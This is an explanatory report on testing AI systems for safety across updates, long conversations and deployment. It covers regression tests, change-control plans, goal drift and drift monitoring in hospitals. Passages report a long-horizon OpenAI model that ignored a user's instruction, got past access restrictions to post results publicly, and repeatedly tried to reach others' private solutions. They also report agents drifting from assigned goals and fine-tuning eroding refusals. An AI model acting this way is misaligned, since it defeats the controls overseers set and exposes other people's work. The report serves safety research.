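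Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. It promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. InfoQ (2026) reported that a user, Stella Laurenzo, independently analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant was increasingly editing code before researching the problem. Her findings fit Anthropic's account, although that account does not confirm all of them.

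Most of the evidence on these cases comes from the companies responsible, and the two Claude cases concern quality more than safety. Still, a hospital that relied on "Sonnet 4" or "Opus 4.6" would not have seen the model's name change in either case.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Developers often fine-tune a general model for a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse dangerous requests after fine-tuning, including on harmless examples. They used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers. After training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Mixing examples of safe refusals into GPT-3.5 Turbo's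 training data lowered the rate, but only to about 20% at best.

Guo, Chen and colleagues suggest a reason in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They found that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning could raise the share of unsafe responses from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The internal signal for refusal was still there, but the signal for compliance outweighed it in the model's last layers. A few safety examples could restore the refusals, which supports the view that the model had not lost the relevant knowledge.

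*SafeTune* (2026) studied a case close to the hospital's chatbot by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

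Repairs need the same testing as updates. One repair method in *SafeTune* raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 60.0% but lowered it on another set of harmful requests from 81.5% to 76.5%. A different repair, applied at full strength, cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

Medical fine-tuning doesn't always have the same effect on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with general ones and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese, two medical models scored lower than the Qwen3 models they came from. The smaller model's score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger model's score fell further.

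A single test of one fine-tuned model may also give a misleading result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the test several times to get a reliable estimate.

### A regression test, step by step

For a new version of the triage model or the chatbot, the hospital or its supplier could proceed as follows.

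1. Record every part of both versions, including prompts, tools, filters and settings.
2. Choose the test cases before seeing any results from the new version. Include routine cases, rare emergencies, every patient group that has its own limit, and cases that earlier versions got wrong. For a chatbot, add requests it should refuse and reasonable ones it should answer. If medical standards have changed, have doctors update the correct answers.
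3. Write down the limits the new version must meet, such as the highest acceptable rate of missed emergencies in each group.
4. Run the old version twice to see how often its answers change by chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions in the March version and 7.0% in the June version. Between versions, 27% of its answers changed.
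5. Run the new version on the same cases, using the servers and filters that real users will use.
6. Sort the cases into four groups: right in both versions, wrong in both, fixed by the update, and newly wrong.
7. Have doctors read the newly wrong cases, then compare the results with the limits. If the hospital accepts the update, it should keep the old version ready to restore.

The test is necessary because nobody can reliably predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found newly wrong answers after even the slightest changes in how developers trained a model. In *MUSCLE* (2024), these errors were more common when the update improved overall performance only slightly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in the models' outputs and found none that worked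 in general.

### When accuracy rises from 90% to 92%

Suppose the test has 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The update fixed 60 failures and turned 40 correct answers into wrong ones. McNemar's test, a standard test for comparing two sets of yes-or-no results on the same cases, ignores the 900 cases where the versions agree and asks whether the other 100 split unevenly:

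(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 400 / 100 = 4.0

If the two versions were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 4.0 is just enough, by the usual standard, to conclude that accuracy improved. An exact calculation gives a 5.7% probability of a split at least this uneven, so the evidence is borderline. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate groups of patients would give a probability of about 12%, which is why testers should use the same cases for both versions.

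*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact, one-sided form of the test that checks only for a decline in accuracy. This update would pass easily, because if the versions were equally accurate, chance alone would produce at least 40 newly wrong answers among the 100 about 98% of the time.

But neither form of the test distinguishes between kinds of mistakes. If the 60 fixed mistakes were false alarms and the 40 new ones are missed emergencies, the update does more harm than good whenever a missed emergency is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Even a few missed emergencies among the 40 could be enough to reject the update. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are urgent and the old version missed 6 of them, or 3%. If the new version misses those 6 and 10 more, it misses 16, or 8%, which is twice the hospital's limit of 4%.

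New errors can also be more dangerous than old ones of the same kind. Nurses may have learned that the old version underrates abdominal pain in older patients and made a habit of checking those scores. They have no reason to check the 40 cases where the system used to be right.

Researchers call newly wrong answers negative flips, but papers calculate their rate differently. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives 4.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* divides it by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. Anyone who sets a limit on negative flips has to specify which rate it uses.

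Even if the new version makes no catastrophic errors in a test of 1,000 cases, its true rate of such errors could be as high as about three in every thousand patients. Small losses can also add up over a series of updates. If each update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, each drop may look like chance, but eight of them lower it by four points. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

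### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical regulators approve a device based on evidence about a particular version, so a significant change can require a new review. This protects patients from untested updates, but it can delay fixes. A predetermined change control plan partly solves this problem. Before release, the manufacturer specifies which changes it may make, how far they can go and how it will test them. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a full new review.

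A plan for the triage model might allow the supplier to retrain it once a year on newer records from the same kinds of patients, using the same readings. The new version could miss no more than 4% of emergencies in any age group, and doctors would have to review every newly missed emergency. The plan would not cover extending the model from adults to children.

The idea came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise such a plan along with the device, so that changes within the plan need no new application. In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

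Britain's MHRA supports these plans, but they have less legal basis in the UK. In October 2023, the MHRA joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles, one of which is that a plan should be "focused and bounded". In 2026, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* noted that the UK's medical device regulations did not yet include the plans, and that the MHRA's guidance was still high-level and untried. According to the NHS, the government intends to include the plans in upcoming changes to the regulations.

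The workshop, held in February 2026, was part of a programme in which the MHRA tries out rules on real products, including a tool for triaging skin lesions. The report presents the participants' views, not MHRA policy. Participants generally agreed that a plan should not cover changes that raise a device's risk class, and felt it should also exclude changes nobody can adequately monitor. They wanted a way to assess the combined effect of many small updates, but could not say when these add up to a new product. They disagreed about how closely regulators should be involved in each change.

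These plans work best when the manufacturer controls the whole system. If a manufacturer's summarising tool relies on another company's language model, that company may change the model without telling the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's plan can't limit changes it doesn't know about. The manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of other changes, and a way to delay updates until it has run its own tests.

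### Freezing a system

Readers could take the incidents above as an argument for never updating a system that works. A frozen system's test results stay relevant, and its users learn where it fails. For a triage model that runs on the hospital's own computers and stays within its limits, leaving it alone is often the safest choice for a while.

But if the model is frozen, its miss rate can rise past the limit as the patients change. Retraining might prevent this. A frozen system also keeps its known faults, and its defences stay the same while attackers find new methods. According to the MHRA report, updates may be necessary to keep a system safe as real-world conditions change.

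Freezing a system may not be possible. A hospital that rents a model can keep using the same version, but it can't stop the supplier from changing its servers or withdrawing that version. In 2023, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Even a hospital that runs the model on its own computers has to install security updates, which can change how the model runs.

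A better policy is to freeze the system for a fixed period. If tests on past data support the claim that the model will keep working for 12 months, the hospital could set it to expire then. It could start testing a replacement well before that date, or sooner if live results get worse. It can run the replacement alongside the old model for a few weeks without showing nurses the replacement's scores. If the replacement fails its regression test, the old model should still expire on schedule unless recent cases show that it remains within its limits. If they don't show this, the hospital would have to restrict the old model to patients for whom it still works, or have nurses do triage without it.

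## Testing safety over long conversations and tasks

A frozen model can still behave differently as a conversation gets longer. Suppose that at 8 a.m. a nurse opens the chatbot that summarises patients' notes, and keeps using the same conversation until evening. For each reply, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits. By the two-hundredth reply, the model's input can include up to 199 earlier exchanges as well as the current patient's notes, along with any mistakes the model made in those exchanges.

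A run is one continuous conversation or task, from first input to last output. If an AI agent carries out the task, its later inputs also reflect its earlier actions. For example, an agent that orders the wrong dressings for a hospital on Monday has to work with that stock on Tuesday.

### Time or length

The working definition covers such runs if t counts messages instead of months. Pₜ is then the distribution of everything the model receives at message t, including the history, and the risk must stay within τ at every message up to T. Like the bank's lending model, the chatbot helps produce the data it later receives.

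The opposing view is that the problem is context length, the amount of text a model has to process at once, rather than time. A model has no clock, so if the nurse pasted the day's whole conversation into a new window, the model would respond just as it would have at 8 p.m. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces (2026)* links falling performance to growing context, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input. On this view, a hospital could test its chatbot on long documents instead of simulated shifts.

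Time affects the model only because its inputs change as time passes, and the same is true of the triage model. If the length view is right, a long stretch of irrelevant text should do as much damage as an equally long stretch of real conversation. Most of the evidence below goes against this prediction.

### One request spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete requests into pieces. One request is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then reveals one fact per message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will say 3 hours and have to correct itself to 5.

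The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each conversation ten times. They also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check that the rewording had not made the requests harder. These are the average scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
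| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. This percentage is relative to the original score, so GPT-4.1's drop from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries counts as 51%. When the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so rewording explains little of the loss.

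Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each request to separate lost ability from unreliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly what a model achieves in its best runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. (The fall in aptitude is 15% in the conference version by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026).) The two percentages have different bases, so they do not add up to 39%, but most of the damage came from unreliability.

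However, aptitude is a generous measure. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets the maximum aptitude score. The result shows that the models could usually still succeed in some runs. A nurse has only one conversation, so if the chatbot fails in it, it doesn't help her that it might have succeeded in another.

The fall appeared in conversations of only two messages. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the request into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models have trouble recovering from early mistakes, though it is weak evidence that their behaviour gets steadily worse as a conversation grows. Another comparison supports this. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message, but 76.6 when the user revealed them one by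 one and then repeated them all in a final message. That final message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance falls, but they argue that this happens because the models misjudge what the user wants, not because they lose capability. They report a method that greatly reduces the loss. If they are right, a hospital could fix the problem more easily, but its chatbot would be no safer until it did.

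When Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some of the models lost only 10% to 20%. Neither experiment measured safety. Laban suspects that models do worse in real conversations, because his simulated users never change their minds.

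### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages.

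OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message and switches only temporarily. Testers therefore have to record which model wrote each reply, since early and late replies in the same conversation may come from different models.

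OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had cut the number of responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also put the new model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. "Reliable" here means that the model responds as OpenAI's own specification prescribes, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts conversations or replies. If it means 95% of conversations, one in 20 contains a failure. If it means 95% of replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure.

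OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to connect a request with warning signs from earlier in the conversation. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry such signs into a user's later conversations. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

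OpenAI gave no rates from before or after the update, but a rate that rose by half cannot have started above 67%, or it would have ended above 100%. The earlier model therefore failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the test cases on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so the model probably did better in ordinary use. The choice of cases may also explain how the company could report over 95% reliability in October and still find so much room for improvement by May. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

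### Goal drift in agents

An agent can also depart from its instructions gradually, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as making a profit, while news stories and emails pushed the agent towards a conflicting one, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each step was one trading quarter, and the researchers ran each setting 20 times. They scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

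After 30 quarters, agents simply told to maximise profit had drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those simply told to minimise emissions had drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal almost eliminated the drift.

It did not work as well when the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily, for up to 64 quarters, and then switch back. The longest runs contained over 90,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

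Arike and colleagues also tested whether length explains the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token, keeping the number of tokens the same, and the agents drifted much less on nearly every measure. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Agents may therefore be copying patterns in their own history, but the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

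In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps. But the researchers ran each test only ten times, and a model that drifts in a quarter of its runs has about a 6% chance of showing no drift in ten runs.

The result also depended on what had happened earlier in the run. Several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across settings. This matters for any service that switches models during a task, because a model that passed a test from a clean start may take over a run that has already gone wrong. In a related test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps.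 Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, so a hospital could not assume that a safety instruction added halfway through a run would take effect.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department, which shows that drift is not always dangerous. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted was therefore moving towards what a doctor would want. The drift score measures how well the agent obeys its instructions, so it measures safety only if those instructions are safe.

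*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict (2026)* gave coding agents a constraint to follow over several steps and found that they drifted from it. It links the drift to three factors: how well the constraint matched the model's own values, the pressure to break it, and the context that had built up.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested much longer runs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens in total. The score is the agent's net worth at the end. Each model had five runs, and one person with no prior knowledge of the task played once, for five hours.

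| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In one short run, it assumed an order had arrived before it had, and failed to stock the machine. It then decided to close the business, could not make sense of the continuing daily fee, and tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that went off course, and few recovered.

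The agent had access to only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any saved notes it looked up. The 25 million tokens are the total across all 2,000 messages, an average of about 12,500 per message. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the 30,000-token limit was reached. This is evidence against the explanation that agents fail simply because their history gets too long, though an agent might still fail because it has lost access to something important.

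These models are old, and net worth measures competence more than safety. *AutoVend (2026)* describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year and has a version in which several agents compete. The paper also points out that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, an agent could cheat a supplier and still finish the year with a profit.

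### What OpenAI's earlier tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures by a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had tested the model before letting some staff use it, but the tests had not revealed these failures. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but it followed conflicting instructions from the task's website, got past restrictions on outside access and posted the results publicly. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems, and kept trying after a security check blocked it.

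The model made the public posting after about an hour of attempts, whereas earlier models had given up. A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no failure. OpenAI also noted that each step in such a run can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would approve, so a test that grades each action separately can miss the problem. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training for this made the new model follow its instructions for longer.

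OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring of whole runs. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The post contains no failure rates and is the company's account of its own model.

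### From one step to a thousand

Even a very low failure rate per step can be too high for a long run. If each step is safe with probability 1 − q and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are safe is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If an AI system independently has a 99.9% chance of behaving safely at each step, it has only a 36.8% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of behaving safely throughout a 1,000-step run. For a 99% chance of a fully safe run, the chance of unsafe behaviour at each step can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 1 in 100,000.

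The steps in a real run are not independent, because each one shares a history with those before it. Suppose a system does 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. If 99 runs go perfectly and an early misunderstanding makes 10% of the steps in the other unsafe, the average failure rate is 0.1% per step and 99% of runs are safe throughout. If every run contains exactly one unsafe step, at a random point, the average rate is also 0.1%, but no run is entirely safe. Testers can't tell from the average per-step rate how many runs are safe, so they have to count whole runs.

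The failure rate may also rise during a run. If it is 0.01% per step for the first 100 steps, 99% of runs get through those steps safely. If the rate stays constant, 90.5% get through 1,000 steps. But if it rises by 0.01 percentage points every 100 steps, reaching 0.1% in the last 100, only 57.7% get through. A test of 100 steps would give the same result in both cases.

Errors can also persist. Suppose a run starts in a safe state, each safe step has a 0.1% chance of making the run unsafe, and the agent then has a fixed chance of recovering at each step.

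| Chance of recovery per step | Average length of an unsafe spell | Share of runs in an unsafe state after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 steps | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 steps | 9.1% |
| 0% | The rest of the run | 63.2% |

In all three cases, only 36.8% of runs never enter an unsafe state. Recovery reduces the time an agent spends in that state, but how much this helps depends on the harm. If the chatbot corrects a wrong summary before the nurse reads it, the patient is unaffected. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's public post, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work.

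### Designing the test

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its chatbot becomes less safe during a shift. It tests the chatbot with notes that record both a penicillin allergy and a new prescription for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. A safe summary has to mention the conflict. The hospital places these notes at message 1 in some runs and at message 50 or 200 in others. It also prepares many similar cases so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones. Each run should contain only one case, because the chatbot's reply flagging one conflict could prompt it to look for another.

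If early and late results differed, the cause would still be unclear. The hospital can narrow it down by placing the same case after different histories of equal length.

| History before the test case | What it helps to isolate |
| --- | --- |
| One long block of unrelated text | The effect of length alone |
| 199 routine exchanges with correct replies | The effect of a normal conversation |
| The same exchanges, five with wrong replies | The effect of the chatbot's own mistakes |

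Scripted histories make the comparison fair, but they may not resemble what the chatbot would have written itself. The hospital should also let some runs develop freely, with testers playing the nurse. If it studies requests that arrive in pieces, it has to check that the pieces preserve the original information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation? (2026)* checks this by requiring a model to score at least 80% as well when all the pieces are given in one message as it does on the original request.

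The test needs many runs. Suppose the chatbot misses the conflict in 2 of 100 runs when it comes early and in 10 of 100 when it comes late. If position made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 3% of the time. With 20 runs at each position, the same rates might produce no failures early and two late, which could easily be chance. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of whole runs are safe, the hospital would need 299 runs without a failure.

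The grader should apply the same standard to summaries at every position. If the grader is a language model, replacing it can change the scores. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran's *MultiChallenge Update* re-ranks the models on a test of long conversations after the test's developers switched to a grading model that agreed better with human ratings.

The hospital should report the failure rate for each part of the run, because an average over the whole run can hide a high failure rate near the end. The report also has to count runs that ended early. *Vending-Bench* ended a run when the agent could not pay its fee for ten days in a row, so averages for later days covered only the agents still running.

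If the chatbot stays within its limit up to message 50 but not at message 200, the hospital can require nurses to start a new conversation after 50 messages. Laban's team similarly recommends that, when a conversation goes wrong, users ask the model to summarise all the requests so far and begin again from that summary. This removes the model's earlier mistakes from its input, but the summary may also omit facts that the next reply needs, such as the penicillin allergy. That omission would be dangerous, so the hospital has to test restarted conversations as well.

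## Monitoring a system after release

A hospital can test its triage model on later records, after updates and over long shifts, and still not know how well the model is doing with this week's patients. To find out, the hospital has to monitor the model, which means repeatedly measuring the deployed system's inputs, outputs or results. Which of these the hospital measures affects what it can notice and how soon, as two medical cases show.

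### A surge in sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to alert staff to patients who may have it. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

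| Week beginning, in days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10%. A simple rule that warned staff when it passed 12% would have gone off in the week beginning on day 14, about a week before Michigan acted. (The figures combine 24 hospitals, so Michigan's own share may have risen sooner or later.)

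It is less clear whether the alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes them as spurious and attributes them to a change in the patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to set off an alert correctly. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, mentions both explanations in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

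The cancelled operations can explain only part of the change. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the fall in patients would have raised the share to 14%, but it could not have added 410 alerts a day. Those must have come from newly admitted patients or from higher scores among the others. Even correct alerts might have been little help, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. The nurses' reports and the alert counts showed that the burden on staff had grown, but hospitals could have learned whether the model had become less accurate only by checking its results against patients' diagnoses.

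Local checks are still needed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's performance varied widely between institutions, and only a small share of its alerts were correct.

### A software upgrade in breast screening

Breast-screening clinics call a woman back for more tests if her scan looks suspicious. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran an AI system on past scans from a regional programme in Scotland. After a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled, even though the AI had not changed.

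The researchers responded by setting a separate recall threshold for each version of the equipment's software. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled women with 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening and 47 of the 138 found between rounds. The scans dated from April 2016 to March 2019, as de Vries and colleagues note, so no clinic was acting on the AI's results when the recall rate jumped.

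A daily count of recalls would have revealed the problem almost immediately in live use. Suppose a clinic screens 100 women a day and the AI normally recalls 5. A count of 15 or more would occur by chance less than once in 7,000 ordinary days. Measuring missed cancers would have taken far longer, because they may not be found for years.

A more recent trial found a shift of this kind before it could affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence treatment, and found the data had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

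Such shifts may be common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK's breast-screening programme, and found that settings differed between machines and software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure how this affected any AI system, but it gives screening services good reason to record the software version with every scan, so that staff can check whether a jump in recalls followed an upgrade.

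### Comparing inputs with a reference period

A hospital can monitor its model's outputs by counting alerts and recalls. It can also monitor the model's inputs, track the model's errors as correct answers arrive, or estimate those errors without correct answers.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing inputs | Records of recent and earlier inputs | New kinds of patient, or equipment that records them differently | New correct answers for the same inputs, and whether a change does harm |
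| Tracking errors | Correct answers for a fair sample of cases | Any sufficiently large rise in errors, whatever the cause | Small or very recent rises, and harms that the loss doesn't count |
| Estimating errors | A model whose confidence matches its accuracy | More cases that the model itself finds difficult | Confident mistakes |

To compare inputs, the hospital first chooses a reference period in which the model worked well. It divides a reading such as age into ranges, or bins, and records the share of patients in each. It then calculates the same shares for recent patients and measures how far they have moved. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

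PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is bin i's share in the reference period, pᵢ is its current share, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. Suppose half the patients in the reference period were under 50 and half were older, but 70% are now under 50. The index is

(0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17.

By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 is small and one over 0.25 is large, so 0.17 is worth investigating. But the index doesn't account for the number of patients. In a group of 20, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 happens by chance about 12% of the time, whereas a 70/30 split in a group of 2,000 is almost certainly a real change.

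The index also can't show whether the change is harmful. Suppose the model gets 2% of younger patients and 6% of older patients wrong, for an overall error of 4% when the two groups are equal in size. If 70% of patients are younger, the error falls to 3.2%. If 70% are older, it rises to 4.8%. The PSI is 0.17 in both cases, so a hospital that retrained its model after every such alarm would sometimes do so when the error rate had fallen.

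Concept shift can cause the opposite problem. If doctors start treating a mildly low oxygen level as urgent, as in the earlier example, and 5% of patients have one, the model gets another 5% of all patients wrong. The PSI for every reading is still zero, because the patients and their readings haven't changed.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) shows how hard it is to predict which events will set off an input alarm. The study monitored data from several hospitals. It found no shift when two of them switched to a more sensitive version of a blood test for heart damage, but it found shifts at another hospital after a change in how often staff used two other blood tests.

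### Drift detectors on chest X-rays

A hospital can't simply sort images into bins to check whether they have changed. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to detect changes, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 appeared at a three-site hospital system in Canada. The AI model checked each X-ray for 14 conditions. One detector compressed each image into a short list of numbers and tested whether the lists had changed. Another tested whether the model's outputs had changed, and a third combined the two methods.

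The combined detector found the change that COVID-19 caused, but after a delay. The model's AUROC (another name for AUC, averaged here over the conditions) hardly moved. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance scores are a poor way to detect drift. For safety, however, the steady score could mean either that the drift did little harm or that the score didn't measure it. For example, a model that labels a new disease as normal may keep its score on the older conditions.

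The researchers also artificially altered the mix of patients. The combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but picked up an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector could pick up a 40% increase in male patients. With 500, it found no convincing evidence of even the largest increases. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and by then an alarm may be too late to be useful.

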